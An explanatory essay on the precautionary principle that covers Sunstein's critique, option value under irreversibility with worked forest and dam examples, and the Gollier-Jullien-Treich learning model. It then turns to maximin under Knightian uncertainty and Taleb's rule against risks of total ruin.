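# Irreversible Harm, Catastrophe and the Precautionary Principle: When to Pay to Keep Options Open

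## What is the precautionary principle, and how can it be read as paying to keep an option open?

The core idea of the precautionary principle is that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. In his 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein traced the principle from German environmental policy of the mid-1970s, through the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, to at least fourteen international documents and the treaty of the European Community. The United States never adopted it as a general rule, but some American statutes come close. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

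Much of the debate about the precautionary principle is over whether it gives any guidance at all. Its critics have been more receptive to the narrower idea that it can be worth paying something to delay a decision when a loss would be permanent and knowledge is improving.

### Weak and strong forms

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse them from taking cost-effective steps to prevent it. Under this weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty alone does not justify delay, but a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat looks small.

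Under the strong form, an activity that might cause serious harm must be restricted until someone shows it to be safe, even if the evidence of harm is speculative. People usually cite the Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers, and labour and environmental activists. It calls for precautionary measures wherever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect have not been established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It omits Rio's two qualifiers, that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. The final declaration of the 1994 European "Seas at Risk" conference is blunter, saying that if the worst case is bad enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is reason to stop it.

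### The objection that the strong form gives no guidance

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, thought no reasonable person could object to the weak form. He argued that the strong form gives societies no direction, because regulating also creates risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both regulating and not regulating. This differs from the more common criticism that precaution makes societies too timid.

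Sunstein's most familiar case is the drug lag. A government that requires long testing before a medicine reaches the market protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it also keeps effective drugs from patients who need them now, some of whom may die. Requiring long testing and not requiring it both risk serious harm, so a regulator who applies the strong form of the principle to both can do neither. Banning the insecticide DDT also trades one harm for another, though the two harms fall on different people. Sunstein thought a ban was probably justified in wealthy countries, but in some poor countries DDT is the cheapest and most effective way to fight malaria, so a ban there exposes people to the disease. Similarly, banning nuclear power tends to increase the use of coal.

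Sunstein illustrated the problem with arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, he reported, a limit of 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. Tightening it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ran from $7 million to $50 million, and at the low end a $200 million rule might cause as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein did not vouch for any of these estimates, but his argument did not depend on their accuracy. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires so little evidence of harm that it applies to speculative harm from regulation as readily as to speculative harm from arsenic.

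If the principle is this empty, its popularity needs explaining. Sunstein offered an explanation in these articles and developed it in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). People, he argued, see only some of the risks in front of them, and the principle seems to give an answer because the other risks have dropped out of view. Several habits of mind decide which ones drop out:

- Availability: people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, so air travel worries them more than heat waves do.
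- Loss aversion: people mind a loss from the present state of affairs more than they value an equal gain, so the side effects of a new drug weigh more than the cures they never had.
- Neglect of probability: people fix on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents took precautions, such as extra driving, that probably raised their risks.
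- Trust in nature: people assume that natural things are safe and that danger comes from human interference.

A reviewer of the book in the magazine America objected to this picture of an irrational public and argued that Sunstein's paternalistic remedies undercut people's rights. The psychology explains how people could fail to notice that the principle is empty, but it doesn't show that the principle is empty. That claim rests on the drug lag and similar examples, and defenders have focused their replies on those.

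### What defenders answer

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel uses the name "dilemma objection" for the combined criticism that the principle's weak form is true but trivial and its strong form is incoherent. He defends the principle but finds most existing replies to the objection inadequate.

Some defenders would apply the principle only to threats that pass a fixed threshold of evidence. This screens out far-fetched fears, but the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects pass the same threshold. Per Sandin, another philosopher, proposed interpreting precaution relative to a context. For example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics takes a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel answers that nobody setting policy on antibiotics has good reason to ignore resistance. Ignoring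 it would be the same error that Sunstein accuses the public of making. Other defenders argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But governments also act when they regulate, so this distinction can count against a new rule as easily as for it.

Steel's own answer starts with the three parts of any precautionary rule, which are a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. Policymakers can adjust all three to the case at hand. He adds a consistency requirement, that the version of the principle that demands a precaution must not also rule it out. He also adds an efficiency requirement, that policymakers should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test. He answers the charge of triviality by reading the weak form as a constraint on methods. It counts against any decision procedure that lets scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely, and some procedures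 in use do this, such as requiring proof that benefits exceed costs before acting.

A carbon tax shows how the consistency test works. The version "if an activity might lead to catastrophe, restrict it" supports the tax, because unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, and concludes that this would not be a catastrophe. The rule therefore supports the tax without also ruling it out.

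Drug approval is a harder case. A rule against anything that might cause deaths fails the test, because slow approval might cause deaths too. The regulator would need a narrower version, perhaps one that applies only where animal studies show a particular toxic effect, so that it rules out the drug but not the delay. There may be no sensible version of this kind, and Steel accepts that in that case the principle cannot justify the measure.

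This reply seems to answer the charge of contradiction, but it moves most of the difficulty into the choice of terms. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that Steel never defines "catastrophic" or "irreversible", and that his verdict on the carbon tax depends on comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one without any common measure. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023), which also defends the principle, lists among the standard criticisms the old complaint that its formulations are too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions.

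In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed to rebuild the principle around catastrophes, irreversible harms and margins of safety. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, named two of these parts. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should pay a premium to stay able to prevent an irreversible harm until they know more. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should give special attention to risks with extremely bad worst cases, even when those risks are unlikely or have no known probability. The argument for the catastrophic harm principle relies partly on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The argument for the irreversible harm principle comes from economics and does not require maximin.

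### The option argument

Economists had worked out that argument three decades earlier, in two independent papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that a planner could develop now or later but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, had in mind a ring highway around Paris that would run through public forests. All three concluded that a planner who replaces each uncertain future value with its average, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, will take the irreversible step too often, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk itself.

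Suppose, for example, that a government can permanently clear a forest for farmland. Clearing it now is worth 100. Preserving it is worth either 0 or 180, with equal chance, depending on something nobody yet knows, such as whether one of its plants yields a useful medicine. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so clearing looks better if the government must make a final choice now.

Suppose a year of research will reveal which of the two values is true. Waiting costs the government a year of farm income, worth 10, so clearing after the wait brings 90 instead of 100. If the plant proves useful, the government keeps the forest and has 180; otherwise it clears and has 90. The expected value of waiting is half of 180 plus half of 90, or 135, well above the 100 from clearing at once.

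| Course of action | Forest turns out worth 0 | Forest turns out worth 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now, for good | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preserve, whatever the research finds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 90 | 180 | 135 |
| Clear now, if restoring the forest is free | 100 | 190 | 145 |

Waiting remains the better choice even if delay costs a good deal more. If the year's delay costs c, waiting is worth half of 180 plus half of (100 − c), or 140 − c/2, which is more than 100 until c reaches 80. The break-even point is so high because the government bears the cost of delay only if it ends up clearing, which happens half the time.

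According to *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989), a reversible course of action earns this kind of bonus when future benefits are uncertain, there is some prospect of learning more about them, and one of the outcomes is irreversible. In the forest example, if everyone already knows that preservation is worth exactly 90, there is nothing to learn, and the government should clear. If the value is uncertain but the research will reveal nothing, the government ends the year with 90 whether it clears or preserves, and has wasted 10. The research must also be able to change the decision. If the two possible values were 0 and 80, the government would clear after either finding, and waiting would be a pure loss.

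To see why irreversibility matters, suppose the government could restore the forest at no cost. It should then clear at once and collect the first year's 10 while the research goes on. If the forest proves worthless, the government keeps the farmland and ends with the full 100. If the forest proves valuable, it puts the trees back and ends with 10 plus 180, or 190. The average is 145, which beats waiting by the first year's income of 10. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, make the general point that when a decision is completely and costlessly reversible, the prospect of better information can be left out of the analysis. Free restoration is an extreme assumption, though, and in this example waiting is again the better choice if restoration costs more than 20.

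Much therefore depends on what counts as irreversible. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls that when he and John Krutilla first raised the issue in the 1970s, they were told both that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards, and that nothing is, because people with enough money and technique can repair a damaged landscape or find a substitute for it. Fisher answered with examples. Removing a dam does not restore the valley, because sediment has built up and the banks have slumped. Burning a coal deposit is also irreversible, but other fuels can replace the coal, while nothing can replace the Grand Canyon for people who care that it is the real one. On this view, a decision is irreversible if it removes later choices or can be undone only at very high cost, and irreversibility is a matter of degree. Fisher adds that an irreversible decision may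 still be worth taking once the loss of the option is weighed with everything else.

### How much the option is worth

Option value, in the sense used here, is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Economists call this quasi-option value, because "option value" was already the name of an older concept that depends on people's attitudes to risk. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

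In general, let B(0) be the later benefit if the land is still wild, B(1) the later benefit if it is developed, and E the average over all possible cases. A planner who will learn the truth before deciding can expect E[max(B(0), B(1))], because they can pick the better use in each case. A planner who will learn nothing must pick one use for all cases, and can expect only max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]). By Jensen's inequality, the average of the best outcomes is never smaller than the best of the averages, so the option value, which is the difference between them, is never negative. Developing now is worth the same to both planners, because it fixes the later use whatever they learn. The prospect of learning can therefore give a planner a reason to wait, but never a reason to develop sooner.

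In the forest example, leaving the trees alone for a year is worth 135 to a planner who will learn and 90 to one who will not, so the option value is 45. Adding this to the average value of preservation gives 135, which is the correct figure to compare with the 100 from clearing. The research itself is worth only 35 to the government, because without it the government would have cleared the forest and received 100. In general, Fisher and Hanemann distinguish option value, which is the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, from the overall value of information, which is never greater.

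The proof assumes that the choice is all or nothing, that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, and that only development is irreversible. These assumptions suit a forest better than many other things. Money spent on protection can also be impossible to recover, and the economist Christian Gollier and others later found that in more complex settings the prospect of learning does not always favour earlier precaution.

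Researchers' estimates of option value have been modest but sometimes still decisive. Fisher and Hanemann analyzed a partly hypothetical case based on a wild relative of corn found high in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant grows back every year without replanting and is immune to several major corn viruses. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit through new breeds of corn, and a 90 percent chance that developing the land would pay. On those assumptions, expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, and the option value was $0.328 billion. Development was the right choice only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than the option value. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would have developed the land for any immediate advantage.

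A study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand by Albers, Fisher and Hanemann, which Mäler and Fisher summarise, used more realistic data. It divided the area into four plots and compared preservation, light use and permanent conversion to farms and eucalyptus plantations over three periods. Much of the uncertainty was about whether the park would keep a viable population of Asian elephants and the income that came with it. Option value made up 1.6 percent of the total, but it reversed the decision on one plot. Conversion, which would have halved the local parkland, was the better choice when the calculation used averages, but preservation was better when the calculation allowed for learning. An option value this small can reverse a decision only when the alternatives are already close in value.

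American law already requires something like a payment for such an option. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they commit to it, and the study must list any irreversible commitment of resources. The study costs money and often delays the project, which corresponds to the 10 in the forest example. In return, the agency learns more while it can still change its mind. The Act does not require the agency to act on what it finds. An agency that would build the road whatever the study showed has paid for an option it will never use, like the government whose forest was worth 0 or 80.

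## Do irreversibility and the prospect of learning always favour earlier precaution?

In the forest example, only clearing the land was irreversible, so keeping options open meant leaving the trees standing. In pollution control, the precaution is usually hard to reverse too. A company that fits costly filters to a power plant and then learns that the smoke was harmless cannot get its money back. The value of keeping options open is therefore also a reason to wait before fitting the filters.

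### What "irreversible" can mean

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) examined this weakness in his own principle. He began by asking what environmentalists mean when they call a harm irreversible.

When people call a harm irreversible, they often mean that it is serious and lasting. Losing a wisdom tooth or a tiny forest with no wildlife is permanent, but neither loss calls for a special principle. On this reading, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle amounts to little more than the idea that large, long-lasting harms deserve more prevention than small or brief ones. Sunstein thought it would then be just part of a principle about catastrophic or significant harms.

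People sometimes call a loss irreversible because the thing lost is unique and no payment could make up for it. Those who regret the extinction of a species, for example, do not think of it as a financial loss. Sunstein took this idea from environmental ethics and thought it fitted extinction better than option value does. He added that a unique thing is not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect even their children. This meaning affects how officials should think about a loss, but it doesn't determine how much they should spend to prevent it.

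Economists who write about options define irreversibility more narrowly. They call an investment irreversible if it is a sunk cost, meaning that the investor cannot recover the money if the decision turns out to be wrong. Spending on advertising is a sunk cost, while money in a bank account is not. Sunstein concluded that this definition gives his principle a distinctive and plausible basis, but most precautions also involve sunk costs.

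### Irreversible losses on both sides

Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives a numerical example of an investment that cannot be recovered, such as a dam. The dam costs 500 and brings in 200 at once. Later it will bring in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chance, and later sums are divided by 1.1 to give their present value. Investing now is worth −500 + 200 + 500/1.1, or about 155. Waiting until the later return is known, and investing only if it is high, gives a half chance of gaining 1,000 − 500, which is worth 0.5 × 500/1.1, or about 227. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the dam because its expected value is positive, but waiting is better because it is worth more.

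The arithmetic is the same if the 500 buys equipment for cutting carbon emissions, the 200 is the damage it prevents straight away, and the 1,000 is the damage it prevents later if warming proves serious. The option argument therefore favours delay. But in this example, equipment bought late works as well as equipment bought early. Suppose instead that emissions in the first period do some harm that no later investment can undo. If that permanent harm exceeds 160 in the bad case, investing now is better. The result depends on which irreversible loss is larger, the wasted equipment or the lasting pollution.

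Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, modelled a pollutant that builds up over time. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent. But it may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be wasted. If it builds a lot of equipment and then learns that the damage is low, it cannot quickly reduce the amount it has. In Kolstad's model, early precaution is no longer the best policy if a society must control at least as much pollution later as it does now.

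In 2004 Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, used the option argument to support early action on climate change. He reasoned that because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, modest cuts now give us the option of stopping or slowing warming later at a lower cost. Part of the saving would come from the cheaper technology that early cuts encourage. Sunstein called the argument correct and important but incomplete. Posner counted the build-up of gases as irreversible but overlooked that the money spent on preventing it can't be recovered either. Cutting fossil fuels can also lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own.

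Sunstein still favoured larger cuts in emissions, because he judged the irreversible losses from climate change to be greater than those from preventing it. That judgement about the size of the losses does not follow from the option argument. Thomas Schelling, by contrast, argued that later generations will almost certainly be richer, so it makes little sense for the present generation to pay for their problems. The usual reply is that waiting also leaves those generations with fewer choices.

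Treich's account of the ozone layer shows how waiting can do harm. By 1974 governments had reason to think that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but they did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the chemicals responsible, until 1987. Treich grants that in 1974 a catastrophe looked unlikely and that cutting emissions would probably have cost far more than the expected benefits, but he objects that this calculation left out the permanence of the damage and the prospect of learning more.

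American courts have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. For years some federal appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable, so they readily halted projects that had not had a proper environmental review. They made an exception where the halt would itself do irreparable harm. For instance, stopping a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. It added that the balance will usually favour protection where environmental injury is likely.

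### When flexibility is the danger

The option argument also assumes that whoever holds the option will use it well. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would steer towards the Sirens if he could. Countries adopt constitutions partly to keep later majorities from doing certain things, and a threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it. Sunstein uses the term "precommitment value" for what people will pay to give up a choice in such cases.

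Regulators may have similar reasons to limit their own future choices. Suppose the government with the forest expects a logging company to control the forestry ministry by next year. The ministry would then clear the forest even if research showed it was worth keeping. The government may do better to put the land into a permanent trust now, even though this rules out clearing it if the research finds nothing of value. But Sunstein points out that people can argue for precommitment on either side. A permanent ban on a technology protects the public from a weak future regulator, but it also prevents a competent one from allowing safe uses.

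An option can also disappear without anyone formally giving it up. In a 1989 case about the studies required by the National Environmental Policy Act, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that a late study may change nothing because officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one they have barely begun. He wanted courts to count this risk as a harm when deciding whether to stop work. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* uses a two-period model of an irreversible decision. It finds that the precautionary principle applies more often when the same person decides in both periods, and also when research does more to reduce uncertainty.

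### When today's consumption adds to tomorrow's harm

In the forest example, today's decision affects the future only by removing a later choice. But with many pollutants, present use adds to future harm directly. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and the risk from asbestos grows with the length of exposure. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether the prospect of learning still favours early precaution in such cases.

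The model has two periods and one product, which is free but may be toxic. People consume c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction d of c₁ remains in the second period, so exposure is then dc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure does damage t, measured in lost consumption, and nobody knows t at the start. Well-being in the second period is v(c₂ − t(dc₁ + c₂)), where the utility function v converts consumption into well-being. Each extra unit of consumption adds to well-being, but by less than the one before.

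Two hypothetical societies begin with the same beliefs about t. One will receive new evidence before it chooses c₂, and the other will receive none. Under Gollier and colleagues' interpretation, economics supports the precautionary principle if the society that expects to learn consumes no more in the first period than the other.

Expecting to learn has two opposing effects on first-period consumption:

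- The wealth effect raises it. A society with better evidence can use the product freely if it looks safe and sparingly if it looks dangerous, so it gets more out of the product on average. Being better off in the future, it has less reason to hold back now.
- The precautionary effect lowers it. A society that responds to evidence will have very different levels of exposure depending on what it hears, and after a reassuring report it will expose itself heavily to whatever risk remains. Seen from the first period, its future is more variable, which is a reason to hold back.

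The size of the wealth effect depends on risk aversion, the dislike of risk itself, while the size of the precautionary effect depends on prudence, the tendency to set more aside when the future becomes riskier. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence by P = −v‴/v″, where v′, v″ and v‴ are the first, second and third derivatives of v. Gollier and colleagues found that the precautionary effect exceeds the wealth effect only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, or P ≥ 2A.

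The proof for small risks shows where the 2 comes from. When people have chosen c₂ as well as they can, the average value of one more unit of second-period consumption is approximately

v′ × [1 + M × (P/2A − 1)].

Here M is the square of the average net benefit from a unit of exposure, divided by the average squared net benefit. Better research raises M on average. The −1 in the inner bracket is the wealth effect, and P/2A is the precautionary effect. The 2 comes from the one-half in the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. If P is greater than 2A, the prospect of learning makes an extra unit of second-period consumption more valuable. Toxic residue from the first period then does more harm, so people should consume less in that period.

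The condition is easiest to interpret for power utility, v(x) = x^(1−g)/(1−g), where x is consumption and a higher g means more risk aversion. With g = 1, which stands for logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra unit; with g = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The derivatives are

- v′ = x^(−g)
- v″ = −g·x^(−g−1)
- v‴ = g(g+1)·x^(−g−2)

so A = g/x and P = (g+1)/x. The condition P ≥ 2A becomes g + 1 ≥ 2g, or g ≤ 1. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and the prospect of learning makes no difference.

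This result seems odd at first, because the less risk-averse societies are the ones that take more precaution when they expect to learn. The comparison is between a society that expects to learn and an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so the result doesn't mean that less risk-averse societies are more careful overall. A very risk-averse society might consume little of the product in either case.

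The condition P ≥ 2A is also stricter than the familiar assumption that richer people mind a given gamble less, which requires only P ≥ A. Power utility belongs to a wider family in which 1/A is linear in consumption, and the same kind of test settles the question for every utility function in that family. Gollier and colleagues proved that no general rule exists outside it, because for any other utility function better information lowers early consumption in some situations and raises it in others. P ≥ 2A is again the rule if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values.

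### Adding irreversibility to the model

So far nothing in this model is irreversible, because people can clean up what they left behind by, in effect, consuming a negative amount in the second period. Gollier and colleagues then required second-period consumption, c₂, to be at least zero, so that the toxic stock can fall no faster than it decays naturally. This brings back the irreversibility effect that Arrow and Fisher described. Bad news may make people wish they could remove the residue, and consuming less at the start leaves less of it. The irreversibility and precautionary effects both favour early restraint where P ≥ 2A and one of the special cases applies, but they can conflict where P < 2A.

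A simulation in the paper shows how large these effects can be. Damage per unit of exposure is either 1.15 or 0.8, with equal probability, and 90 percent of first-period consumption stays toxic. Research shifts the odds from even to at most 70 to 30. At those odds, bad news raises the average damage from 0.975 to 1.045 per unit, so each unit now does more harm than good and people would like to remove some of the residue.

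| Risk aversion | First-period consumption as information improves, if clean-up is possible | The same, if clean-up is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| g = 1 | Does not change | Does not change at first, then falls |
| g = 2 | Rises | Falls slightly over one range and rises over another |

With g = 1, irreversibility alone justifies precaution, but only if the research is informative enough that bad news would make people want to clean up. With g = 2, a modest improvement in expected information can call for slightly less early consumption, while a further improvement can call for more early consumption.

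Gollier and colleagues also cite Alistair Ulph and David Ulph, who found in 1997 that the irreversibility effect can fail in what they called a textbook model of global warming. In some versions of that model, a society that expects to learn more should emit more greenhouse gas today, even though it cannot remove the gas later.

### How strong is the case that remains?

If power utility is a fair description of people's preferences, much depends on whether g is above or below 1. Gollier and colleagues collected estimates in 2000 that ranged from 0.1 to 100. Explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would require a value of about 30. With g that high, and leaving irreversibility aside, the prospect of learning is a reason to consume more of a suspect product now. Estimates this far apart cannot settle a policy, but they give little support to the view that the prospect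 of learning favours precaution as a general rule.

The choice of g may also have shaped early economic advice on the climate. Many climate models of the 1990s used logarithmic utility (g = 1), and several found that the prospect of learning had little or no effect on the best policy. People cited these findings to support modest cuts in emissions. Gollier and colleagues suggested that the models may have found no effect because they combined g = 1 with no limit on reversing emissions, a combination that also gives no effect in their own model. They left this explanation for others to test.

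They doubted that irreversibility in their sense matters much for the climate, since the limit has an effect only if people will one day want to remove more greenhouse gas than they emit. Tipping points are a reason to take irreversibility more seriously. If warming beyond some level sets off a change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, that continues even when emissions fall, later cuts cannot undo earlier emissions. Narain and Fisher built a model with a possible catastrophe, greenhouse gases that partly never decay, and abatement equipment that nobody can resell. A possible tipping point strengthens the case for early cuts, but the sunk cost of the equipment is still a reason to delay them. If people can locate the tipping point only by crossing it, waiting teaches them nothing useful, and the case for staying well clear of it has to rest on the size of the loss.

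Two of the three economists, Gollier and Treich (2003), later set out conditions under which the precautionary principle is efficient, in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*. They also explained why competitive markets and countries that share a global pollution problem are unlikely to produce precautionary policies even when those conditions hold. In *Option Value and Precaution* (2012), they accepted that irreversibility supports the intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility. But they judged that this prescription has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh that of irreversibility. Their verdict seems right for pollutants that accumulate, but it weakens the option argument less in simple cases like the forest.

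Claude Henry, one of the economists who first worked out the option argument, came to think that this line of research had missed the point of the precautionary principle. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, objected that Gollier and colleagues treat precaution as a problem of known risk, in which a single set of probabilities represents scientists' beliefs. International declarations on precaution instead refer to missing or inconclusive evidence, when scientists may be able to say only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent. On this view, the central question is how to act when the probabilities are unknown, and it arises even if nobody expects to learn more.

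## Does a possible catastrophe justify more precaution than its expected cost?

The option argument works only if someone expects to learn more. The case for special care about catastrophes rests on the size of the loss, so it applies even where there is little left to learn. For example, Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that scientists can calculate with good confidence the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth. A government that knows this chance must still decide whether to spend more on preventing a collision than the expected damage would justify.

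### Counting an unlikely catastrophe in full

In the modest version of his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, Sunstein asked only that regulators count catastrophic risks at their full expected cost. A one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths then counts the same as 200 certain deaths. At $6 million per life, a government should be willing to pay up to $1.2 billion to remove the risk.

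This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but governments often do less than it requires. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports that some of the climate models behind the US government's estimates of the cost of carbon ignored extreme outcomes. The Supreme Court has also let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

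It is less clear that people want catastrophes to count for more than their expected cost. Sunstein asked 176 law students to compare a catastrophe with a more likely but smaller disaster. Of the students, 41 percent gave priority to the smaller disaster, 22 percent gave priority to the catastrophe, and 36 percent ranked the two equally. Public reactions to real accidents can suggest that people do give catastrophes extra weight. Stefánsson notes that Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, but few people would call 552 deaths on the country's roads in one year a catastrophe.

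Sunstein nevertheless saw grounds for paying more than the expected cost. One is limited risk aversion. People buy insurance even though it costs more on average than it pays out, and a society might also pay extra to avoid an extreme loss. Another is that a count of deaths can understate the harm, because some losses also destabilise a society. If losing 200 million people were three times as bad as the deaths alone, the one-in-a-million risk would be equivalent to 600 certain deaths, and removing it would be worth $3.6 billion.

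Such a premium is still compatible with standard decision theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. But the theory gives catastrophes no special status beyond how bad they are. Someone who follows it will accept a small enough risk of any disaster in return for a good enough chance of something slightly better than the present.

Sunstein also argues that governments tend to delay prevention because its costs fall on today's voters, while its benefits may arrive after today's politicians have left office. A principle that favours precaution could offset this bias, but an official who already gives catastrophes their full weight has no reason to correct for it again.

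His remaining ground is Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. An expected cost is a loss multiplied by its probability, so a regulator who has no probability cannot calculate an expected cost.

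### Maximin and Gardiner's principle

Maximin is a way to choose without probabilities by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines in detail a version of the precautionary principle that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based on maximin in 2006. Gardiner imagines a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, which seems sensible if you know nothing about the odds. But if you knew that A carried only a one-in-ten-million chance of being shot, and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, A might be the better choice.

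Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls, who relied on the rule in his theory of justice but thought it suited only special circumstances:

- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

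Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined catastrophe could justify any precaution. He thought climate change met all these conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. He thought one could reasonably argue that genetically modified crops met them too. Sunstein remarks that the example of crops now looks badly out of date, as does nuclear power, which the philosopher Jon Elster used in a similar argument. Gardiner's conditions are reliable only if whoever applies them can judge which threats are realistic.

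### Objections to maximin

If all of Rawls's conditions hold, maximin may be too obvious to need a principle. Anyone would pay $1 to remove a catastrophic risk of unknown probability, for example. Most real precautions cost far more. Sunstein argues that following maximin on climate change would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty, so societies would not care "very little" about what they gave up, as Rawls's second condition requires. Gardiner's argument about manageable costs suggests that the sacrifice need only be small compared with the possible loss. This looser condition makes the principle less trivial, but a regulator then has to decide how large a sacrifice is too large.

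Economists also objected to Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Suppose one option almost certainly brings great wealth but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other carries a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example specifies probabilities, which are missing under Knightian uncertainty. People may accept a tiny known risk of the worst case and still avoid it when they don't know the odds. He concedes that the objection can work if regulators know that the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent.

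A deeper objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Some theorists add that anyone whose choices don't fit a consistent set of probabilities can be exploited. For example, a person who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 to win $1. People can refuse to buy such tickets, but Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers can't avoid betting, since even doing nothing about climate change is a bet that the costs of acting would exceed the benefits.

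Sunstein answers that choices reveal beliefs without showing that the beliefs have any basis. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. If someone draws a ball from an urn of 250 blue and green balls without knowing how many there are of each color, the draw reveals nothing about the proportions. Sunstein seems right, but this does not defeat Phillips-Robins's practical argument. If decisions imply probabilities anyway, officials may do better to state them and improve them than to leave them hidden.

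Sunstein thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give a range, such as a 1 to 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Henry and Henry had this kind of case in mind. Sunstein maintains that purer cases do arise, perhaps at the start of a pandemic or with a new technology. He doubts, for instance, that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

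### Does the risk of total ruin need its own rule?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed a stricter rule for the worst outcomes in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. The rule applies whether or not the probabilities are known. They distinguish ordinary harm, which stays local and allows recovery, from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and ends it. Ruin is permanent, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct. They would forbid any action that might ruin humanity or the biosphere until its proponents show that it is almost certainly safe.

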